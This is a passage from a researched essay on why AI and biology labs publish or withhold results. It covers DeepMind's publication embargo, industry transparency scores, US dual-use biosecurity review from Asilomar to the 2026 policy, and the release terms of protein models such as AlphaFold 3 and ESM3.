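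The blocked paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT is harder to judge. Describing how to break a widely used system could help attackers, so there might have been a safety reason to hold the paper. But the scientists said it was blocked because publication would look hostile to OpenAI. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind's side answered that the lab does publish security research under a policy of responsible disclosure. Such a policy requires researchers to tell the owner of a flawed system about the flaw and allow time for repairs before they publish. Both accounts could be true if DeepMind generally followed the policy but made an exception for an awkward case.

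According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. In that statement, DeepMind did not dispute that the rules had changed. The change had a precedent within Google. DP Tribune described an earlier Washington Post report that Google would release AI papers only after having the chance to use their findings in products.

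The timing suggests that founders' backgrounds alone don't explain whether a lab publishes or withholds its research. Demis Hassabis led DeepMind both when it was known for publishing and when it tightened the rules. His academic background may have slowed the change, but it did not prevent it. The Financial Times's sources traced the new direction to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before then thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

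There is less evidence about how DeepMind has applied the rules since. There seems to be no public count of the papers it has delayed or blocked, and it still publishes a good deal of research. It had already released the protein model AlphaFold 3 in 2024 while initially withholding the code. Nolan reported in August 2026 that the lab had become more tightly organised around Gemini and, over the previous year, had moved most of AlphaFold 2's original authors to other projects. Hassabis announced the same month that he would give up day-to-day control and become chairman.

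Researchers have also been leaving. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff through public information, calculated that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from about 12 in 2023. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. That is consistent with Scott Stern's study of job offers, which suggested that scientists accept lower pay in return for being able to publish. But competitors were also offering enormous salaries and shares that might soon be worth a fortune. Staff told Nolan about those offers and about falling morale, so the publication rules explain only part of the decline, and how much is unknown.

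### A security researcher changes employer

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, joined Google Brain after his doctorate in 2018 and left DeepMind in March 2025, a few weeks before the Financial Times report. His post about leaving, *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), is useful because he signed it. He writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

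Carlini argued that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", because the field has a lot to learn in little time and no single organisation will work everything out. He also wanted papers to report what is true, without being polished by press officers or hedged by lawyers. One objection is that a paper about an attack also teaches attackers. Carlini did not answer this at length in the post, but a default of openness allows exceptions, for example through responsible disclosure.

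He went to Anthropic, another company with trade secrets to protect. As he understood its policy, the company does not count methods for training the best models and designing products as research, so it does not publish them. By his account, Anthropic thinks safety should not be a competitive advantage, so it treats safety as research and publishes it. This is also selective revealing, but Anthropic chooses what to withhold by subject, and it publishes on a subject where secrecy could leave other people's systems unsafe.

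His evidence about Anthropic was weaker than his evidence about Google, where he had worked for seven years. His view of Anthropic came from more than 20 hours of conversations before he started there. He acknowledged receiving assurances that another recruit might not get, and warned readers never to trust a company completely. He kept the details of his complaints about DeepMind private, so readers cannot check whether managers had a reasonable security concern about any particular paper.

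### Openness across the industry

Other AI companies also became more guarded. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, published in January 2026, noted that AI companies were withholding research they might once have shared. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scored 13 developers of large models on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

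The fall in scores partly reflects changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote its indicators, raised the standard for several of them and scored four companies for the first time, two of which shared last place. But some companies did become less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to report on themselves, compared with 74% a year earlier.

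Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects. They more readily disclosed tests of their models' capabilities and risks, though often in too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and such overlap can inflate scores. Companies thus tended to publish safety test results and withhold details of how they built their models. Carlini attributed a similar division to Anthropic, but a company concerned only with its market position would have reason to make the same choice.

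Companies that release model weights can still withhold other information. DeepSeek, for example, scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Wan and colleagues did not score Z.ai, so the index can't be used to compare it directly with DeepSeek. Commerce is also compatible with openness. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, and the top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Disclosure may help them sell if business customers want to know what they are buying.

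Zeki found that 21% of people who had recently left DeepMind went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Those two companies now ranked last and second to last in the index among the six that Wan and colleagues had scored every year since 2023. The index measures corporate disclosure rather than researchers' freedom to publish, so the comparison is loose, but many of the leavers do not seem to have chosen their new employer for its openness.

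### Telling safety from advantage

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is withholding results for safety or for commercial advantage. The lab's own explanation doesn't settle the question, because safety is the more respectable reason to give. Many decisions have both motives, and the people who make them may not know which one was decisive. Some observable details do make one motive more likely than the other.

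| What to look for | More likely safety | More likely advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab keeps back | It publishes safety findings and withholds methods | It withholds safety findings that contain no usable attack | Safety papers are also good publicity |
| When the secrecy ends | When someone repairs the flaw or a defence exists | After a fixed wait, or when the product launches | Some dangers have no repair |
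| Results that embarrass the lab | It publishes them | They disappear | Some embarrassing results are also dangerous |
| Who sees the withheld result | People who can reduce the harm, such as the owner of a flawed system | Nobody outside the company | Talks with such people may be confidential |
| Results with no commercial value | It reviews them for danger as well | It checks only the valuable ones | Outsiders rarely see the review |

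The end date is probably the most useful of these signs, because a lab can state it in advance and outsiders can check whether the lab kept to it. The important part is the condition attached to the date. DeepMind's reported embargo had an end date, but six months is about how long a technical lead might last, and there is no obvious reason for a dangerous method to become safe in that time. Responsible disclosure ties the delay to a repair. If no repair is possible, as with a method for making a pathogen, a lab worried about safety might never publish, and only the other signs would help.

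Carlini's division between safety findings and methods is less reliable than it looks. Training methods are the most valuable thing an AI company knows and, for a sufficiently capable model, possibly the most dangerous, so a company could withhold them for commercial or safety reasons. The motive is easier to infer when a company withholds a safety finding. A paper showing that a company's model performs worse than a competitor's gives an attacker little help, so DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish such comparisons is hard to explain as caution about misuse.

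These signs don't help if outsiders never learn that a result exists. The public found out about DeepMind's embargo because scientists talked to a newspaper, most of them anonymously and some only after leaving the company.

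## How have biologists handled results that were dangerous to publish?

Biologists have published most of the results that alarmed people, but since the 1970s they have also developed ways to review such work first. Dual-use review assesses whether someone could misuse legitimate research to cause serious harm, ideally before the research begins and at the latest before publication. It can give scientists a reason to withhold results that has nothing to do with patents or competitors. A professor who starts a company could therefore bring two academic habits, publishing and submitting to review. Publishing seems to have carried over more easily, because American rules on review mostly apply to institutions that take government money.

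### Asilomar and Genentech

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that bacteria carrying the new combinations could spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the group. Nobody could enforce the request, but laboratories seem to have respected it.

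About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, under precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose, and that a few experiments should still wait. They did not propose to keep results secret, and reporters attended. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so participants discussed accidents rather than the misuse of published papers. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for postponing research, but not for withholding findings.

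The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. Two months earlier, Herbert Boyer, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson. Boyer had helped invent the technique and had signed Berg's letter. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, so they did not apply to Genentech, which was privately funded.

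At first this made little difference, because Genentech had no laboratory. It paid for experiments in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, where the guidelines applied, and at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles. Once the company moved into its own building in 1978, compliance was voluntary, though Genentech said publicly that it followed the guidelines. In 1980 NIH added a procedure that let companies submit projects for review while protecting their trade secrets.

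Whether companies complied is hard to establish, since most of the evidence comes from the companies and no federal inspector was checking. They had good reason to comply, because Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to industry, and a scandal might have helped one pass, though none did. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance in 1977, which covered companies as well as Harvard and MIT. The best-known early breach happened at a university, when another UCSF group used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified.

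Complying was also easier for Genentech than for some academics. The company produced human insulin in 1978 from chemically synthesised genes, which the guidelines restricted less than genes copied from human tissue. A rival Harvard team working with copied genes had to take its experiments to a high-security laboratory in Britain. So Genentech's early record is weak evidence of what a company will do when review threatens its main product.

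Genentech adopted both academic habits, publication and review, in some form. Boyer wanted the company's scientists to publish, and they did so once it had applied for patents. The company promised voluntarily to have its work reviewed, and the legal position has hardly changed since. NIH (2026) describes the guidelines as a condition of its awards, and its proposed replacement would keep that limit while covering more kinds of biological hazard.

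### The H5N1 papers

The dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 was about whether to publish them. H5N1 influenza had killed more than half of the people confirmed to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. NIH had funded both teams, which sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature* respectively.

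The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the government to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted about a year.

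The board changed its mind in March. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised papers made the findings look less immediately useful to an attacker. Fouchier, for example, had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. Board members also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature.

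There was also a practical problem, because nobody had built a system for sharing the withheld details. Someone would have had to decide who deserved access in every country with H5N1, and then stop them from passing the details on. A World Health Organization meeting in February had already favoured full publication, partly for this reason. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the March meeting had been weighted towards publication. The new vote is therefore weak evidence that the first recommendation was wrong, since partial release had become unworkable however dangerous the details were.

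The board could only advise, but the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent the revised paper to *Science*. He objected but applied, and received the licence. Export law, unlike the American review rules, doesn't depend on who paid for an experiment.

Scientists still disagree about what such studies have achieved. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, found general agreement that the studies had improved knowledge of how pathogens spread and cause disease. According to two of the sources it reviewed, the H5N1 findings were significant because they identified the types of mutation that could let the virus spread more easily among people. Others replied that such work had not directly produced a vaccine or treatment. Of eight experts GAO interviewed, four thought such research had helped lead to vaccines and treatments,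 and four disagreed.

### The horsepox paper

The horsepox case is closer to that of a university-born company. In January 2018, David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta and Seth Lederman, head of Tonix Pharmaceuticals, reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix had paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

Horsepox is not considered a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination eradicated. Critics argued that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox and that the world already had smallpox vaccines. Evans answered that scientists had known for years that this was possible, since another team had synthesised the much smaller polio virus in 2002. He was reasonable to say that it was already known to be possible in principle, but he underestimated the value of a demonstration.

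*PLOS ONE* sent the paper to its own dual-use committee, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The virus already existed by then, and news reports had described the achievement six months earlier, so the committee could still influence how much technical detail appeared but could not prevent the experiment.

The American rules of the time would not have covered the project, because the virus was not on their list of agents, the laboratory was in Canada and the sponsor was a private company. Commercial interests also favoured publicity in this case, since a firm that wants attention for a new vaccine has good reason to publicise the work behind it. The surveys of life scientists, by contrast, linked commercial interests to secrecy.

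### How US review works

The first government-wide rules came out on 29 March 2012, the day the advisory board met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. The U.S. government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) told agencies to look for dangerous projects among those they funded or carried out. A slide presentation from NIH sets out the test as three questions:

1. Does the research involve any of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, anthrax or highly pathogenic bird flu?
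2. Does it aim to produce any of seven effects? These include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, defeating a vaccine or treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy also counted effects that scientists could reasonably expect without aiming for them.
3. Could someone directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences?

Research that met all three conditions was "dual use research of concern". The funding agency then worked out a plan with the researcher or institution to reduce the risk. The plan could change the experiment, tighten security or settle how and when the researchers would publish. If that wasn't enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or refuse to fund it. An agency could not simply order scientists to cut a paragraph from an unclassified paper, so its main power was its control over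 further funding.

The U.S. government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) added local committees to the process when it took effect a year later. The rationale was that institutions know best what happens in their own laboratories.

The government added further oversight for viruses that might cause a pandemic. In autumn 2014 it paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017 it introduced a framework under which the health department itself would review the most worrying proposals. According to GAO, NIH referred only four projects for this review between 2018 and July 2025. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. For comparison, NIH was supporting about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving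 the 15 listed agents.

In May 2024 the U.S. government issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* to replace all these rules. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) summarises the two categories of research it covered as dual-use research of concern and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to revise or replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways.

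The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. It keeps almost the same seven effects but drops the list of 15 agents, so it can cover experiments with any biological agent. It prohibits federal funding for research that aims to produce one of the effects, produces one, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if significant harm to society could result.

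Research that only might fall into this class can still receive funding after review. The lead scientist decides whether a proposal qualifies and confirms the answer in writing. If it does, a local committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest helps weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work out of the prohibited class. A single national body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if possible, and may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists reported no such risk. If an experiment turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and up to five years of future life-science funding.

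The new policy is strict about experiments but fairly mild about papers. A risk plan can require scientists to alert a journal before they submit a manuscript, and the policy suggests that journals consider extra review. It does not give any official a general power to stop publication.

Much of this had not yet been put into practice in late 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one section and 180 in another to issue guidance, so the deadline is either mid-November or mid-January. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still reported that the research NIH had flagged would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements.

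### Whom the rules bind

The 2014 and 2026 policies both apply to research institutions, including corporations, that take federal money for life-science research.

| Where the work happens | 2014 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded project at a university | Review, if it involved one of the 15 agents | No funding if dangerous; national review if it might be |
| Privately funded project at a university with federal life-science grants | Review, if it involved one of the 15 agents | The university must identify such work and report it once a year, but is only encouraged to assess the risks and prevent dangerous work |
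| Spinout with federal life-science grants | Same as a university | Same as a university |
| Spinout without them | Encouraged to set up its own review | Encouraged to do so; failure may affect future eligibility for grants and contracts |

A professor can therefore take an experiment outside the rules without changing it. At the university, the rules cover even a company-funded project, because other laboratories there take federal grants. If the professor moves the project into a spinout funded only by investors, no committee has to review it. Genentech moved outside the rules in the same way when it left UCSF in 1978.

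The government knowingly left this gap open. In *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), the White House science office (OSTP) replied to public comments on the 2014 policy and confirmed that institutions without federal life-science funds did not have to comply. The office had received 38 responses, mostly from universities, hospitals, professional associations and individuals, and it listed no category for companies.

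The 2026 policy doesn't close the gap either. According to its first footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would take a new law. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the 2025 executive order separately called for a strategy on research without federal funding. More than 14 months later, the policy contained only a promise that a working group would explore the options. The policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including AI models for biology, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation of concern.

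For privately funded work at universities, the new policy is broader than the 2014 policy because it covers any agent. It is also arguably weaker, because it requires identification and an annual report instead of a review. Agencies will treat these reports as proprietary business information where appropriate, so the public may learn little about them.

Even privately funded laboratories must follow the federal "select agent" regulations if they possess, use or transfer the most dangerous pathogens. The regulations covered all 15 agents on the old list. But those regulations deal mainly with handling and security, and the programme that enforces them did not conduct dual-use reviews. A spinout could therefore comply with every safety rule and still publish a paper that no outsider had assessed for misuse.

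The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a U.S. Senate committee sent to the full Senate that September, would create an independent board. According to GAO's description of the bill and its House counterpart, the board would approve federal funding for high-risk projects, so it would not review the work of a company that never applied. GAO has also recommended that a single federal body evaluate the combined risks of high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on potential pandemic pathogens. The government had not acted on this recommendation as of December 2025.

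The rules for ordering synthetic DNA, the material used in the horsepox project, make the same division. Recipients of federal funds will have to buy from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could use existing legal text to extend the system to everyone else.

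### Is review too narrow, too slow and too late?

For years critics complained that review covered too little. A list of 15 agents is easy to apply, but it misses new agents and work on harmless ones that shows how to do something dangerous, as the horsepox work did. Of the 18 comments OSTP received in 2013 on whether to widen the scope, 11 favored keeping it as proposed or narrowing it. Eight warned that a broader policy would harm research. OSTP kept the list, arguing that many institutions had never done such reviews. One commenter had proposed dropping the list and judging every experiment by the seven effects alone, which is close to what the government did 13 years later.

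The 2026 policy drew the opposite complaint. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines its categories too broadly and would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared its vague wording. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to scare scientists away from infectious-disease research in general.

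The government replies that the old rules were the confusing ones. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, calls the new policy a single, clear standard and says it is not intended to impede basic or applied research. The policy offers some guidance on borderline cases. An experiment has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, not if it is merely possible in theory. Two careful committees could still disagree about what is non-trivial, and a scientist who risks five years without grants will probably avoid borderline experiments.

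Delays are more serious than the 90-day target suggests. An NIH grant application already takes most of a year, and urgent projects can get a decision within 30 days. The longer delays came from rewriting the rules. The 2025 order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but it took more than 14 months, and Huxiu reported that 40 suspended projects were still waiting in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts interviewed in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) warned that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Supporters of a pause can answer that a lost year of research is recoverable, while an escaped pandemic virus may not be. That argument is strongest for the few experiments that could start a pandemic and rather weak for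 most tuberculosis research.

Outsiders also struggle to judge whether review works. GAO found that health agencies told other parts of government about the risks they had identified and the precautions they had taken, but published much less. Four referrals in seven years could mean that very few projects were dangerous, that scientists avoided proposing dangerous ones, or that reviewers missed some. The 2026 policy requires the national body to report on its recommendations every year, which may help.

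The H5N1 and horsepox papers support the objection that review comes too late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference three months before the advisory board asked him to withhold the details, and Evans's team had finished its virus before *PLOS ONE*'s committee saw the manuscript. Since 2012, the rules have addressed this by requiring review of the proposal and further checks as the work proceeds. But no proposal can predict every result, and early review requires someone outside the project whom the scientists must consult. University scientists applying for federal grants have to consult the funding agency, but at an investor-funded spinout, the first outsider with a chance to object may well be a journal editor, and only if the company decides to publish in a journal.

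## What happened when protein and genome models became commercial?

Developers of protein and genome models mostly became less open when they planned to earn money from drugs. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Some protein models predict the shape from the chain, others design new proteins, and genome models learn patterns in DNA. Researchers use all of them to search for drugs and vaccines. Biosecurity specialists worry that these models, or more capable successors, could help someone engineer a more harmful toxin or pathogen.

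The table compares five releases by developers with different origins and sources of money.

| Release | Origin | Published | Withheld, and the likely reason | Licence at release | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion (2023) | David Baker's group at the University of Washington | Paper, code and weights | Little by the university group | Commercial use allowed | Baker co-founded the drug company Xaira in 2024; the university group released RFdiffusion3 in December 2025 |
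| Boltz-1 (2024) | MIT | Paper, code, weights and training data | Nothing comparable | Commercial use allowed | Boltz-2 followed in 2025, also open; the developers formed a company |
| AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) | Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs | Paper, outline of the algorithm, limited hosted access | Code and weights, mainly to protect a drug business | Non-commercial | Code in November 2024; weights for academics on request |
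| ESM3 (June 2024) | EvolutionaryScale, founded by former Meta researchers | Paper, code and weights of the smallest model | Larger models, probably for commercial reasons; virus data, for safety | Non-commercial | A nonprofit bought the company in 2025; the small model's licence now allows commercial use |
| Evo 2 (February 2025) | Arc Institute, a nonprofit, with university partners | Paper, code, weights and training data | Data on viruses that infect animals and plants, for safety | Commercial use allowed | *Nature* published the paper in 2026 |

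### AlphaFold 3: a paper without code

DeepMind released the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, its earlier protein model, in 2021. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper later won a Nobel Prize for that work, which they shared with Baker. Also in 2021, Hassabis launched Isomorphic Labs to apply DeepMind's research to drug discovery, and the two companies developed AlphaFold 3 together. The new model could predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs.

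*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without any code. Readers got a free website for non-commercial research and pseudocode, which describes an algorithm's steps but cannot be run. The website initially allowed 10 predictions a day, later raised to 20, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. It accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims, that the model worked on new drug-like molecules. Meanwhile, Isomorphic Labs described in *Rational drug design with AlphaFold 3* how its own drug designers were using the model.

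Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. The journal then published a revised version that he had not seen.

Within a week, Dunbrack and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, had written to the journal. In their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, they accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company using an academic publication to advertise something that nobody else could check or build on. They wrote that so little disclosure would have been fine for an announcement on a company website. They also estimated that other scientists would need months to turn the pseudocode into working software.

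The complaint follows closely from the economics of open science, in which scientists earn recognition by disclosing their findings. DeepMind had received recognition for a paper in *Nature* while withholding much of what a university group would have had to disclose. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, accused *Nature* of a double standard and feared that it would lower expectations across the field.

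*Nature* responded in an editorial that the private sector funds most of the world's research and that much of this research is never published in a journal. It said journals should work with companies so that more of it goes through peer review. That argument is reasonable if companies would otherwise publish nothing, but it doesn't explain why the reviewer couldn't see the code in confidence.

The protest led DeepMind and Isomorphic to promise, within about a week of the paper's publication, to release the model with its weights for academic use within six months. The letter had more than 500 signatures by then, and more than 1,000 scientists had signed it by the end of May.

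DeepMind released the code that November, and *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) added a link to it in the original paper. Anyone could now download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could apply for the weights, so everyone else would have to train the model again.

The terms have loosened since, but only for the code. Google's request form for the weights, *AlphaFold 3*, shows that the code earlier had a non-commercial licence. By June 2026 the code's licence permitted commercial use, according to Google DeepMind's download page, also titled *AlphaFold 3*. Under the terms on the same page, access to the weights is still at the company's "sole discretion". More than two years after publication, many academics could therefore test AlphaFold 3, but a drug company could not use the original model.

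### Was the reason safety or commerce?

The suggestion that safety explained AlphaFold 3's missing code came from *Nature*. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers many factors when it allows exceptions to its code policy, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). In that statement, she was describing how the journal makes such decisions and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous.

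DeepMind had published its own view, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), on the day the paper appeared. Griffin and colleagues reported that the company had consulted more than 50 experts during AlphaFold's development. They concluded that the model "can be safely released" and did not materially increase risk compared with similar tools already available. They argued that AlphaFold 3 predicts structures and does not design new proteins, and that a public archive already held the structures of many viral proteins. The website did block a small number of viral sequences, but they presented this as a trial of screening methods for more powerful future models.

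This assessment covered DeepMind's planned release through a server that could refuse requests. A model can be less safe as a download than on a server, so the assessment doesn't rule out a safety reason for withholding the weights. But within days of the protest, the company agreed to give academics the weights, and the model is unlikely to have become less dangerous in that time.

DeepMind had also initially said that offering only a web server balanced access for researchers against protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reproduces part of *Nature*'s news coverage. The restrictions fit that commercial aim well because excluding new drug-like molecules and all commercial users kept out the companies that might compete with Isomorphic or pay it for drug research.

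ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from a society of biochemists, pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason for limiting AlphaFold 3. The company had cited unsafe uses when it withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, an earlier model that predicts which genetic mutations are harmful. DeepMind was evidently willing to cite safety when it thought the reason applied, so its silence about AlphaFold 3 counts against the safety explanation.

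Secrecy would also have been a poor safeguard, because the pseudocode let other scientists rebuild the model. A team at MIT had an open equivalent by November 2024. AlQuraishi's laboratory and its partners released a preview of another, OpenFold3, in October 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use. Withholding the code gave Isomorphic a commercially valuable head start of several months, but a delay that short does very little for biosecurity.

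Isomorphic released less about its next system. In February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a "drug design engine" that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins and small molecules fit together (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The company published a 27-page report on the results but has no plans to explain how it achieved them, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*. AlQuraishi called the system a major advance and added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic had drug-development deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions.

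Isomorphic's report is the kind of company announcement that the scientists who protested in 2024 had said would be acceptable. They won access to AlphaFold 3 but could not make the company publish the model's successor. The report also gives some support to *Nature*'s warning, since a company that expects criticism for publishing only part of its work can avoid that criticism by not submitting a paper.

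In *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026), DeepMind and Isomorphic offered trusted partners access to their newest systems for work on outbreaks. Isomorphic has a unit that would use IsoDDE to design treatments with governments and health authorities. Choosing users could reduce misuse, but it also suits a company with a trade secret, so the programme is weak evidence of why IsoDDE is closed.

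### Boltz and Xaira

MIT's open equivalent was Boltz-1. According to Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*, its developers wanted companies as well as academics to be able to use such a model. In 2025 they released Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a potential drug will bind to a protein. Drug companies usually have to estimate this with slow physics calculations, so they would probably have paid for the model that the team gave away.

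At that point the developers were still at a university. They have since formed a public-benefit corporation, a business whose legal purpose includes some public good as well as profit. It raised $28 million in January 2026 and agreed to work with the drug company Pfizer (TechRepublic, *Boltz Bags $28M Funding and Pfizer Partnership for Biomolecular AI Boost*, 2026).

The founders explained their reasoning in *Science at the speed of inference*, published on the website of the venture capital firm a16z. They wrote that more than 100,000 scientists were using their models, including people at all of the 20 largest drug companies. They said that releasing the models had shown them where the models failed and had brought more testing than any single laboratory could pay for. But they thought scientists also needed products, and an organisation to maintain them, which "academic code releases"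 could not provide.

These are commercial arguments for openness, and they may be sincere, but they still allow the company to keep some of its work private. Preqin, a financial data firm, says Boltz's paid subscriptions include proprietary models. Preqin's short business profile is weak evidence, but if it is right, Boltz has already moved from academic release towards selective revealing.

By contrast, Baker's group released RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, in 2023 under a licence that let companies use it freely. In April 2024 Baker co-founded Xaira Therapeutics, which started with more than $1 billion, and some of the researchers behind the group's design tools joined the company. Baker stayed at the university, where his institute released RFdiffusion3 in December 2025 (Teran, 2026, *AIxBio Horizon Scan*).

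Xaira has published some of its work, including a large dataset in 2025 on how cells respond when researchers turn down individual genes, but it does not appear to have released its own protein design models. The company hopes to earn its money from drugs and does not sell models or access to them, so an open model would bring it few customers and might help its competitors.

Baker can therefore publish through the university and build a business through the company, much as Herbert Boyer did when Genentech paid for experiments in his laboratory. The arrangement protects academic release as long as the interesting work stays at the university. It also makes Baker's reputation a poor guide to Xaira. RFdiffusion, for example, is weak evidence about the company because another organisation released it before Xaira existed.

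### Leaving viruses out of ESM3 and Evo 2

EvolutionaryScale's founders developed protein models at Meta until it disbanded their group in 2023. In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale launched ESM3 and announced more than $142 million in initial funding. ESM3 can design a protein from a partial description of its sequence, structure and function.

The largest version of EvolutionaryScale's model has 98 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The company released the weights of only the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion. It planned to offer the complete models through hosted access, free for academic research, according to The Decoder. The open model's licence prohibited all commercial activity, explicitly including drug development.

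The safety measures were separate from these terms. EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses from the open model's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that handles a protein's function. The company said outside experts had found that the benefits of release outweighed the risks.

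EvolutionaryScale had both commercial and safety motives, which are easier to separate than they were for AlphaFold 3 because the company used a different measure for each. Its ban on drug development protected its business but did nothing to stop someone from making a poison. It removed data on viruses for safety, although this made the product worse for some paying customers.

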